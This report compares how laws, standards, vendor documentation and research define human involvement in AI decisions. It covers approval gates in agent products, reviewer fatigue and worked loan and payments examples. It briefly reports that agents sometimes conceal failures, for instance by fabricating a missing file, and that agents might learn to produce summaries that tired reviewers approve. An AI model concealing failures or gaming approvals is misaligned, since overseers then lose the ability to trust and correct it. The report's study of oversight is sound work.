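The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, traces its origin to efforts to create "a set of consistent definitions and principles" for the responsible use of AI. The *Model AI Governance Framework (Second Edition)* (2020) describes three approaches to human involvement: human in the loop, human out of the loop and human over the loop.

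According to the second edition's list of changes, Singapore's PDPC clarified the human's supervisory role in "human-over-the-loop". That makes the phrase similar to the informal "on the loop", although the British defence card lists "over" and "on" as separate positions. The full wording of Singapore's three definitions is unconfirmed.

The PDPC also renamed the relevant section, replacing "AI Decision-Making Model" in the title with "the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making". The new title is clearer, since "model" could easily be taken to mean the software.

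An organisation chooses an approach by considering how probable harm is and how severe it would be. It has to consider these separately because multiplying them can hide important differences. Suppose one system has a one in ten chance of costing a customer 5 dollars, and another has a one in 100,000 chance of costing a customer 50,000 dollars. The average loss is 50 cents for both, but a company might refund the first kind of mistake and want a person to prevent the second.

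Deciding what that person should do is much harder. If the company puts a human in the loop for the second system, the reviewer will look at about 100,000 correct decisions for every wrong one. Most people would stop paying attention after a few thousand. Supervision with alerts for unusual cases might catch more mistakes than an approval gate, even though the gate looks more protective. It is unconfirmed whether the framework assigns one of its three approaches to each combination of probability and severity.

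Like Canada, Singapore starts from possible harm, but its framework is for organisations in general. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) describes it as a voluntary set of principles and recommendations, including that AI decision-making should be explainable, transparent and fair. The 2020 framework is separate from the one Singapore published for AI agents in 2026.

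### An officer who approves everything unread

Suppose the loan officer confirms 300 recommendations in ten minutes without opening any of the applications. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to the relevant kind of office in each place.

| Rules | The officer's part | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Too little to stop the decisions from being solely automated | The decisions are prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies |
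| UK, general rules | No meaningful human involvement | The decisions are allowed with safeguards, but restricted if they use sensitive data |
| UK, intelligence services | Enough, if the officer had the opportunity to reject or influence each decision | The decisions aren't "entirely" automated |
| Canada, federal directive | Doesn't take the software out of the directive | The requirements depend on the impact level |
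| Singapore, 2020 framework | In the loop, if the phrase has its informal meaning | No legal penalty, since the framework is voluntary |

For Canada, much would depend on the directive's wording at the higher levels. If it only required a human to make the final decision, the department could argue that the officer did so with each click. That argument would be weaker if officials had to assess the case themselves.

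In the EU and Britain, somebody would have to show that the officer wasn't reading the applications. Two seconds per application is strong evidence, but most cases will be less obvious. An officer who agrees with 298 of 300 recommendations may be careless, or may have read everything and found that the software was nearly always right. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an early suggestion from the ICO that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions might effectively count as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, but an officer whose manager expects 300 decisions in a morning doesn't have much of that confidence.

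Under the British rules, the right to human intervention applies only to solely automated decisions. An applicant can therefore ask for a human review if the officer never opened the application, but not if the officer read it carefully. To use this right, the applicant would have to find out that nobody had read the application, even though the office's records would show that an officer approved the decision.

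## How vendors and researchers describe human involvement in AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment service, to carry out many steps towards a goal. A large language model usually chooses the steps as it goes along. The loan officer in the previous section had to confirm the same kind of decision 300 times, whereas someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve a file deletion, a payment and an email within a minute.

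Several vendors of agent-building software use "human in the loop" to mean a pause in which a person approves or rejects the next step, which is close to the informal meaning. But one approval can cover a single command or an afternoon's work, and in some products a program can give the approval.

### What one approval covers

Suppose the payments office has an agent that deals with suppliers' complaints. A supplier writes that an invoice is overdue and that its bank details have changed. The agent finds the invoice, updates the bank details, sends the payment and replies. The email is from a fraudster. The office could have asked the clerk for approval in any of these ways:

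| What the clerk approves | What the clerk sees | How the fraud could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | A request to change the bank details, then a request to pay | Each request looks routine by itself |
| The plan | A short outline before the agent starts | "Update supplier record" sounds harmless |
| The session | A request to let the agent use the payment tool until it has finished | The clerk never sees this payment |

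A clerk who approves an agent's entire session is in the loop for the decision to trust the agent, but not for any payment it then makes.

People tire of answering, so asking them about every command isn't necessarily safest. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. A clerk might then notice that the agent changed a supplier's bank details two minutes before preparing a payment to that supplier. For this to help, the agent would have to hold the payment until the clerk has reviewed the changes.

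One drawback of a plan is that the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

### Approvals in OpenAI's software

OpenAI's developer documentation calls approvals "the human-in-the-loop path for tool calls". In its example, a customer-support agent has a tool for cancelling orders that the developer has marked as needing approval. When the agent receives the request "Cancel order 123", the model can still call the tool, but the run pauses until somebody approves or rejects the cancellation.

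The pause also works when the support agent gives part of the job to a second agent. If the second agent tries to cancel an order, the approval request still appears in the main run, according to OpenAI's guide to the feature. The developer can require one approval for using the second agent and another for using the tool inside it.

Developers can also make the agent pause less often. Another example in the guide requires approval only when the agent looks up the weather in San Francisco. An office could use the same kind of rule to require approval only for payments above 1,000 euros. According to OpenAI, a person can also approve or reject a tool for the rest of the run with a single answer. One click could therefore apply to payments that the agent hasn't proposed yet.

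OpenAI tells developers how to force a human-in-the-loop check on every use of certain tools on outside servers. It adds that they can supply a function that approves or rejects these requests automatically, in which case a program does the human-in-the-loop check. No human is then in the loop in the informal sense, though ISO/IEC's vocabulary might count the program as an "external agent".

If nobody answers, the action doesn't go ahead. The developer can store the paused run in a database and resume it later. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with it, because the model, instructions or tools may have changed by the time someone responds. The facts may have changed too. If a customer asks to cancel an order on Friday and a manager approves the cancellation on Monday, the order may already have left the warehouse.

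The developer mostly determines what the manager sees, because OpenAI's software passes the pending requests to the developer's program, which has to display them. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, a guide to another framework for agents, lists "What info should the user see about this interrupt?" among its questions for developers. A screen that shows only "Cancel order 123?" gives the manager little information to base a decision on, but it would be as much a human-in-the-loop feature as a screen that also shows the customer's messages.

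### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has several permission modes that determine what it can do without asking. The table paraphrases Anthropic's descriptions of these modes, and the right-hand column compares them with the informal phrases.

| Mode | What Claude Code does | The user's position |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks for permission | In the loop |
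| Accept edits | Edits files and runs common file commands in the working folder without asking | On the loop for edits, if the user is watching |
| Plan | Reads files and explores, but doesn't edit the source code | Can read the findings before any editing starts |
| Auto | Approves actions automatically, with background checks that they match the user's request | On the loop if the user is watching, otherwise out of it |
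| Don't ask | Refuses actions that no rule already allows | Out of the loop while the agent runs |
| Bypass permissions | Approves actions automatically, apart from a few that no mode approves | On the loop if the user is watching, otherwise out of it |

Anthropic describes Manual, the strictest mode, as reviewing every action, but in its table of modes, it describes the same setting as asking for permission on the first use of each tool. The two descriptions may come from different versions of the product. If the second is right, a programmer who lets the agent use a tool once might not be asked before the agent uses it again.

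The user can also change the mode at any time. A terminal session starts in Manual mode unless something else sets the mode, and pressing Shift+Tab switches it. Claude Code could therefore ask before it edits anything, then edit freely a minute later, so a company that says its programmers use the agent "with a human in the loop" should specify which modes it allows.

When nobody is there to answer, Claude Code refuses the action in "Don't ask" mode, relies on its checks in auto mode, and presumably leaves the question on the screen in Manual mode. Developers who build their own products on Claude Code can add code that asks a person to decide on each request. But Anthropic notes that in some modes Claude Code can approve an action before that code runs, so an approval screen may appear less often than the developer expects.

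These pages show only how the vendors use words, and a vendor can change them with its next release. They also focus on the mechanism. Mitchell and colleagues found that guidance from Salesforce and from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, discusses the roles of a human in the loop but not how people tend to behave during long periods of supervision.

### Attempts at a common pause

AG-UI's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal* is a draft for a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use. It states that there is "no standardized way to handle" interruptions "across different agent frameworks". Under the proposal, an agent's run ends in either success or an interrupt. AG-UI's *Interrupts* states that after an interrupt, the application starts a new run that carries the person's response.

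This could be very useful to engineers, since an approval screen built for one agent might then work with another. It does less to clarify the term "human in the loop", because AG-UI's "human-in-the-loop pauses" include waiting for approval, asking for information and waiting for a policy decision from elsewhere. A person who supplies a missing delivery address hasn't necessarily approved anything, and another program could make the policy decision.

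The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for AI agents, and Singapore published a framework for them in 2026. We have not confirmed how either describes human involvement.

### A claim about ISO/IEC 42001

A company that uses agents may have to show an auditor that people oversee them. Sprinto's *Human oversight & human-in-the-loop evidence*, a page from a vendor of compliance software, advises on how to do this for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage their AI. It claims that the standard "and related guidance distinguish different modes of human involvement", and defines three:

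- **Human in the loop.** A person must review, approve, modify or block the output before a consequential action, such as hiring someone.
- **Human on the loop.** People continuously monitor the live system and can intervene quickly.
- **Human out of the loop.** People are involved minimally or periodically, which is generally acceptable only for well-understood systems with little impact and strong safeguards.

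These definitions are clear and close to the informal ones, but they don't come from the standard. The free preview of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) includes all 26 of its definitions, and none is for human oversight or any of the loop phrases. The standard takes its other terms from ISO/IEC 22989, whose list of AI-related terms doesn't include the loop phrases either.

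The rest of the text is available too, because India has adopted the standard without changes. In Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), the loop phrases don't appear anywhere. "Human oversight" appears only in Annex B, which gives guidance on how to put controls into practice. Among other things, the annex suggests that an organisation:

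- consider what oversight a system needs during its design, especially if the system can affect people
- have reviewers check the system's outputs, with authority to override its decisions
- train the people who do this
- tell users how and when to override the system

None of this distinguishes a reviewer who checks an output before it takes effect from one who checks it a week later.

Sprinto also overstates the standard when it claims that it "requires human oversight to be risk-based, explicit, and supported by hard evidence". The standard requires an organisation to assess its risks, decide which controls it needs, compare them with the list in Annex A and justify leaving out any on that list. None of the listed controls mentions human oversight. The organisation must also consider the guidance in Annex B but, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, doesn't have to document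 or justify which parts it leaves out.

An organisation could therefore, in principle, conform to the standard while its payments agent runs overnight with nobody watching. Designated managers would have to approve the plan for dealing with the risks and accept the risks that remained, but they would not have to approve individual payments.

Some of Sprinto's advice is closer to the standard's text. Under the standard, the need for oversight can depend on an assessment of the system's impact, and one control covers keeping event logs while a system is in use. Sprinto wants the logs to show who approved or overrode an output, why, and under what authority. The standard's guidance on logs doesn't include these details, but they would be valuable evidence if a payment went wrong.

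Sprinto doesn't identify the "related guidance" it has in mind, and a reader would naturally conclude that the definitions are ISO's. The claim about the three modes might still be defensible, since other documents do define loop phrases. Spain's guide to Article 14, for example, defines "in the loop" and "on the loop". But if a contract promised "a human on the loop as defined in ISO/IEC 42001", the two sides would have no definition to consult in a dispute. The European version that Slovenia's catalogue lists for 2026 wouldn't supply one, because it adopts the ISO/IEC text of 2023.

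### Scales for agents

Researchers have proposed ways of grading agents that could be more precise than phrases such as "human in the loop". Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their scale on the user's role, while Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose inspecting the agent's code. The 2023 assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has four levels. The wording of the levels or scores in all three schemes is unconfirmed.

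Rating an agent on a scale of user roles and inspecting its code can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the payments agent's code includes an approval step before each payment, but the clerk has approved the payment tool for the rest of the run. An inspector would find the approval step, although anyone watching the clerk would see that they no longer approve payments. Inspection has the advantage of not requiring anyone to give the agent access to a real bank account. It is also more conclusive when it finds no approval step than when it finds one, since the clerk can't approve individual payments if the software has no step for doing so.

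Mitchell and colleagues object that formal descriptions of the user's changing role leave out how demanding each role is. An "approver" has to judge each step as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and foresee what could go wrong. Someone who gets one request an hour may manage this, but someone who gets one every ten seconds probably can't, even though their formal role is the same.

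### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the usual way of supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Theirs is a position paper, so it reports no new experiment. It extends Bainbridge's point about automation, that people are least prepared to take over a task when they no longer do it themselves. The argument goes roughly like this:

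1. People have to supervise agents while they run. Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, and checking only the final output misses some errors.
2. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Its user, who also has a job to finish, takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.
3. Because the agent does the work, the user loses the practice needed to recognise mistakes. A new employee may never acquire the skill at all.
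4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, future agents may produce more of them.

The evidence for the shortcuts is fairly direct because it includes research on developers who oversee coding agents. The evidence for the loss of skill is weaker because much of it concerns people who use AI rather than supervise it. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay this way is a different task from checking an agent's work, and brain connectivity doesn't show how many mistakes a person would catch.

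Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a warning, calling it a "potential" feedback loop. Research on related problems makes it plausible. Users prefer chatbots that agree with them too readily, and agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by fabricating a file they couldn't find. But showing that supervision itself caused the harm would require measuring the same overseers before and after months of supervising agents, and nobody seems to have done that.

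Mitchell and colleagues don't conclude that companies should give up on oversight. They propose six groups of remedies, applied here to the payments office:

- **Strategic friction.** The clerk records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- **Decision design.** The agent asks only about payments that need human judgement, and software checks the rest.
- **Behavioural monitoring.** The office tracks whether the clerk spends less and less time on each request while approving just as many.
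- **Training and exercises.** The clerk regularly processes some invoices without the agent.
- **Workload and scheduling.** The clerk takes breaks and rotates to other work.
- **Role design.** Nobody who benefits from a payment is responsible for approving it.

Monitoring could include planting known errors in the agent's output, like the forced errors in the Spanish guide but planted while the system is in use. A clerk who missed several could take a break or get more training. In a payments office, a planted invoice would need a safeguard to stop the payment if the clerk approved it.

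Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to manipulate it. A clerk who knows that the office times each review might wait thirty seconds before clicking. Users may also dislike the friction, since some evidence suggests that they prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

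Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people might adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply is fair for users who switch between many agents, but less convincing for a clerk who uses one agent for the same task every day and could well learn where it goes wrong.

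Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records might also help, but point out that users rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a system more simply because it offers one. They answer the objection that better-aligned agents won't need supervision by saying that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws already require oversight.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

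In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed people who oversaw an AI system for three months as part of an ordinary job. The system was a chat assistant that 159 students used for exercises in a university statistics course. It was simpler than most agents, but overseeing it meant reviewing many interactions after they happened, which Faas and colleagues expect to become more common with agents.

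The overseers were the course's eight tutors. Each had to read the anonymised logs of at least five conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

Faas and colleagues use a classification from Baum and Laux to place the tutors "on the loop", because the assistant answered students without them and they could correct it later. But the tutors couldn't stop a bad answer from reaching a student, so in the informal sense they were "out of the loop" while the assistant was running.

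In the first workshop, the tutors described the work as tiring and repetitive. They had plenty of freedom and could manage the workload, but they didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students.

In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks.

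| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by length and similar criteria | Tutors valued the control and found the work more interesting |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors show each other conversations, with comments | One tutor described "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
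| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Tutors said little about it; one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student | It allowed more direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |
| Change in the assistant | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | At least one tutor noticed, but tutors wanted continuous changes |

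The questionnaire results don't always match what tutors said in the discussions. Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. But all except one rated their connection to other people the same as before or lower, even though the tutors praised peer sharing in the workshop. Faas and colleagues suggest that the feature made tutors notice what had been missing. That may be right, but other explanations are hard to rule out with eight people, no comparison group and the end of term approaching.

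The tutors also had no shared idea of what the assistant should do. One tutor saw a behaviour as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody in charge has to decide what good behaviour is. The payments office would have the same problem if it asked a clerk to correct an agent for being "too cautious" without deciding how much fraud risk it would accept.

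The study is mainly about how the work felt to the tutors and didn't measure how many bad answers they caught. A more interesting interface may keep people attentive, but they might also filter out dull conversations that contain serious mistakes. Several tutors said they enjoyed learning from the assistant, but Faas and colleagues worry that overseers who learn from a system could become less able to judge it independently.

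The two papers also differ on when oversight should happen. Mitchell and colleagues want it while the agent is running, because some actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Faas and colleagues point out that nobody could have meaningfully reviewed all 2,493 interactions with the learning assistant in real time, and that later review let the tutors skip most of them. Each approach is reasonable for different actions. A tutor can usually correct a poor statistics hint the following week, but the payments office may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The office could require approval before its agent changes bank details, and check a sample of the agent's emails every Friday.

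## Where the definitions agree and differ, and why no common vocabulary has formed

Nearly all definitions of the loop phrases agree that a person in the loop has more influence on a system than a person on the loop, and that a person out of the loop has the least. They differ on what it takes to count as "in the loop".

The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines set the weakest test, since the person only has to be able to intervene. Flemisch and colleagues set the strictest, since the person must control the system directly. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) also lists the active presence of a qualified operator as a condition. The definitions from Human Rights Watch and from Gipiškis and colleagues are in between. So is the one in Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), under which an application with a human in the loop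 can't complete any task until a person operates it or confirms the result.

The phrase also appears in ISO/IEC TR 24368, a 2022 technical report on ethical and societal concerns. According to *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (Ho-Dac and Martinez, 2024), the report connects human control with having a qualified human in the loop, for example to authorise automated decisions. That example seems to describe an approval gate, but it doesn't define the term.

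The table compares the main documents from earlier sections. "Must" means the result requires the person's action, and "may" means the person can step in.

| Document | What it grades or tests | Which decision counts | Must the person act? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 scale | How person and computer divide the work | A single step | Must up to level 5, may at level 6 | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The machine's independence | The system's whole mission | An external agent must at the lower levels, but it needn't be a person | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it |
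| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | What the system did, and why | No | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| J3016 | Who drives and who handles failures | Driving, but not the destination | Must up to Level 2, and on request at Level 3 | Nobody directly, but regulators use the levels |
| *Losing Humanity* | Human involvement in an attack | Selecting a target and firing | Must in the loop, may on the loop | Nobody |
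| US Directive 3000.09 | Who selects the target | Selecting and engaging targets | Must for semi-autonomous weapons, may for operator-supervised ones | The US Department of Defense |
| EU guidelines of 2019 | The kind of human involvement | Each decision cycle, or the system's use as a whole | May | Nobody |
| AI Act, Article 14 | What overseers are able to do | Outputs of high-risk systems | May, but two people must confirm a biometric match | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 at the earliest |
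| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person really takes part | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Must, or the article applies | Organisations under EU data protection law |
| UK Act of 2025, general rules | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Must, or the decision counts as solely automated | Organisations under British data protection law |
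| Canada's directive | The harm a decision could do | Administrative decisions that software makes or supports | Depends on the impact level | Federal departments |
| Singapore's 2020 framework | Likely harm, as a guide to human involvement | Decisions that AI makes or supports | Depends on the approach | Nobody |
| OpenAI's approvals | Whether the agent pauses | One or more uses of a tool | Must, though a program can answer for some tools | Nobody |

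In this table, Article 14 and the American directive are binding but don't use the loop phrases, and the documents that define the phrases are not binding. The documents also differ on which decision counts, as that column shows, and this is probably the biggest source of confusion. J3016 and OpenAI's documentation both describe things a person must do. Under J3016, a person who tells a stopped driverless car to proceed doesn't change the car's automation level, but a similar click is OpenAI's main example of a human in the loop.

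### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest replacing the image of a loop with the causal question of whether there would still be an output if the person did nothing. They complain that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Their own definitions cover only human involvement while a system is in service.

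A person is in the loop of a decision process, P, if without that person's contribution "no causal chain manifestation of P can effectively generate a decision output". A manifestation is one way the process might run, so the person's contribution must be necessary however the process runs. Baum and Laux call such a person a gate. Even someone who only gives a routine signature is a gate if the output can't take effect without it.

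A person is on the loop if the process always produces an output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. The boundary between gate and switch falls between levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this boundary as just one more step, although the person takes on a different kind of role there.

Being in the loop and being on the loop can look the same when someone intervenes. If a clerk on the loop corrects a payment, the corrected payment would not have existed without the clerk. But that clerk is necessary only for the payments they change, whereas a clerk in the loop is necessary for every payment. A clerk on the loop who watches and changes nothing has no effect on the payments, though watching is still useful because the clerk would have stopped a bad one.

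Baum and Laux divide correction into three kinds by timing:

- **Synchronous.** The person watches the system in real time and can intervene immediately.
- **Asynchronous.** The person reviews past decisions, perhaps every day or week, and changes how the system will behave in future.
- **Anticipatory.** The person sets limits on what the system may do before it acts. This differs from ordinary design because the system is already in service, the limits are for a particular use, and the person can revise them after seeing the results.

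Only synchronous correction can change an individual decision before it takes effect. Anticipatory correction may be the only kind possible for AI agents that act too fast for a person to follow.

Correction is synchronous if it happens before the decision takes effect, regardless of how many hours have passed. Baum and Laux therefore classify a reviewer as synchronous "with latency" if the system releases decisions only after a batch review. This seems to conflict with their own definition of "in the loop", because the batch can't go out until someone has reviewed it. The classification works better for a batch that goes out every Friday whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

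### Who counts as an overseer

Baum and Laux treat human oversight as a special case of being on the loop. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system, and in a position to intervene and substantially reduce the risks from AI. Someone who approves every decision without thinking is in the loop but isn't an overseer.

They therefore compare two EU laws. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a human in the loop, but a perfunctory click could satisfy that requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so they argue that a well-prepared person on the loop could protect people better. The contrast is weaker in practice because data protection authorities don't accept a perfunctory click under Article 22 either.

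Baum and Laux's claim that oversight is always corrective also fits Article 14 imperfectly, because the article's two-person rule for biometric matches is an approval gate. They could reply that one person can have both roles and that they aren't trying to define the Act's terms. But then a lawyer can't simply substitute "on the loop" for "human oversight" when reading the Act.

When one person has both roles, Baum and Laux see a conflict of interest, because the person is checking a process they help run. They suggest having an independent person review overall patterns, or designing the system to reveal when the first person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

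They also distinguish people who form their own judgement from those whose thinking depends on the system. A judge who reads a computer's risk score alongside the rest of a case could reach the same judgement without the score, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display could not do so without the display. Both are in the loop, but the judge is the more independent check. The distinction is one of degree. A clinician who has spent years overseeing a hospital warning system may have picked up its way of assessing risk, and may therefore miss the same patients.

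*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose twenty authors include Baum and Laux, defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Organisations should judge how effective the oversight is by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

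Gaube and colleagues separate the task from its oversight. In their hospital example, the radiologist who uses AI to read a brain scan belongs to the "task layer", and the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses belongs to the "oversight layer". The oversight layer may have three parts: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs over many cases, and compliance oversight to enforce laws and contracts. Their definition requires oversight to be "deliberate", which excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake, because organisations have to assign and train overseers.

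### How dividing a process changes the label

Baum and Laux acknowledge that their labels depend on where one draws the boundaries of a process. In their example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for changing lanes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has anticipatory influence.

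Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the same factory in two ways. A machine makes products, and a worker rejects the faulty ones. In one description, the machine and the inspection are separate systems, so the machine is fully automatic and the worker oversees it from outside. In the other, they are a single system with a human in the loop.

Manheim and Homewood say managers choose whether to treat inspection as part of production or as external oversight, and that the choice has practical effects. A company that treats inspection as part of production might give it to the production manager, who wants to ship as many products as possible. If the company treats it as external oversight, it has a better reason to make the inspector independent.

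### A lender with 1,000 applications a day

An invented case illustrates the effect of these definitions. A lender's software handles 1,000 loan applications a day. It decides 800 of them itself, approving applicants with high scores and refusing those with low ones, and sends these decisions out immediately. It passes the other 200 to a loan officer with a recommendation, and no decision on these goes out until the officer approves or refuses the application. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

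The next day, a supervisor reads 40 of the 800 automatic decisions and can correct any that were wrong. The head of credit sets the score limits and reviews them every month.

| Scheme | The 800 automatic decisions | The 200 referred decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Informal phrases | Out of the loop | In the loop |
| Baum and Laux | The supervisor is on the loop asynchronously, and the head of credit in an anticipatory way | The officer is in the loop |
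| Gaube and colleagues | The supervisor is in the oversight layer | The officer is in the task layer |
| Manheim and Homewood | Oversight after the event, with the score limits as control in advance | Human control |
| 1978 scale | Levels 7 to 10, depending on whom the software informs | Level 5 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | High automation, since the software does part of its mission alone | Partial automation, if assessed separately |
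| Fraunhofer's catalogue | On or out of the loop | In the loop, if assessed separately |
| EU guidelines of 2019 | On the loop, if people could also intervene in the design | In the loop |
| Spanish guide | On the loop for the 40 that the supervisor reads | In the loop |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Depends on whether people can understand, override and stop the software | Depends on the same abilities |
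| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so prohibited unless an exception applies | Outside the article if the officer's part is meaningful |
| UK Act of 2025 | Solely automated, but generally allowed with safeguards | Not solely automated if the officer's part is meaningful |
| Canada's directive, if a federal department were the lender | Covered, at a level that depends on the possible harm | Covered, at a level that depends on the possible harm |
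| Singapore's 2020 framework, if its phrases have their informal meanings | Out of the loop | In the loop |

J3016 covers driving automation and the American directive covers weapons, so neither applies to the lender. IEEE 7001 would measure only how well the lender could explain the decisions.

The lender's whole process has no label under Baum and Laux's definitions. The officer isn't in the loop, because 800 decisions go out without the officer, and isn't on the loop, because the other 200 applications produce no decision by default. The definitions only work after someone has divided the process in two, but the lender's brochure probably describes a single product.

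Even the division into 800 and 200 leaves out an earlier decision, in which the software chooses which applications a person will see, with no human in the loop.

Small changes can move people between categories. If the lender held its letters for two days, the supervisor would read the same 40 decisions before they took effect. For those 40, the supervisor would then be on the loop synchronously and might count as meaningfully involved under British law. For the other 760 applicants, the only change would be that their letters arrived later.

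### What a buyer would not know

Suppose a bank is considering buying the software, and the seller says only that there is "a human in the loop". That is true of the 200 referred applications, but the bank would not know that four in five applicants get an answer no person has considered, including everyone with a low score.

The bank would also not know how much time the officer has for each referral. If a careful reading takes five minutes, one officer can read 96 referrals in an eight-hour day, fewer than half of the 200. The bank could hire two more officers, reduce the number of referrals or accept hurried decisions, but it couldn't choose sensibly without knowing how much time the officer has.

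The bank also can't tell from the phrase what happens when the officer is ill. In this example, 200 people wait, but another product might refuse them automatically after 24 hours. The bank wouldn't know whether the officer sees the recommendation before or after forming an opinion, how often officers disagree with it, or whether managers hold disagreements against them.

The supervisor provides only a weak second safeguard. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure when nothing better exists. The supervisor reads 40 of the 800 automatic decisions made each day, so coverage is 5%. If the supervisor recognises 80% of the mistakes in that sample and can correct 75% of those, the result is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 3%. If the software makes 40 mistakes among the 800 decisions, the supervisor corrects about one of them a day.

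This measure probably undervalues sampling. If the supervisor notices that the software keeps refusing people who have recently changed jobs, the head of credit can change the rules and prevent many mistakes. But that would not help an applicant who has already lost a house because of a wrong refusal.

### Why no common vocabulary has formed

The lack of a standard has several plausible causes. Some of the underlying facts are documented, but the claim that they prevented a standard is mostly inference.

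Different groups wrote the scales. One ISO subcommittee is responsible for the vocabulary of earth-moving machines, and SAE International revised J3016 with a separate ISO working group. The draft of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022) has its own vocabulary for "partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous" machines.

Industries also base their levels on different things. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), the proposal for inspecting agents' code, levels for medical robots and aircraft depend partly on how difficult the task is, while levels for driving do not. AI researchers have also graded systems by how long their tasks would take a person.

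This probably explains why the scales don't match. It explains the missing definition of "human in the loop" less well, because these committees mostly set out to classify machines. Separate committees can also cooperate, as SAE and ISO did.

The best explanation for the lack of a common vocabulary seems to be that one system can contain several loops. The lender has at least three processes that someone could call "the loop": sorting applications, deciding them and adjusting the rules. The same problem arises with a missile in the British defence card and with a factory in Manheim and Homewood. A committee defining the phrase for all of AI would have to say where a decision starts and ends in every industry. SAE had to do this only for driving, and even SAE avoided the loop phrases. The ambiguity is well documented, but the claim that it deterred other committees is an inference.

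Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but does not specify whether they must be in the loop or on it. A committee writing a standard to support it therefore needs to explain how to override an output more than it needs to define "on the loop". Ho-Dac and Martinez argue that standards are important for terminology and can add technical detail to a legal definition. Manheim and Homewood worry about this reliance on standards because lawmakers have assumed that oversight works and left standards bodies to define it.

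The EU AI Act can't be the original reason that no common vocabulary has formed, since people were already arguing about phrases like "human in the loop" in weapons policy in 2012. The Act may encourage new definitions as well as make them unnecessary. For example, Spain's guide to Article 14 brought back phrases that the Act had left out.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is the clearest official objection to "levels of autonomy". The board, which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed many studies of these levels that the department had paid for and found them counterproductive because they focused on the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator. The studies also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, when some functions may need a human in the loop while the computer handles others at the same time.

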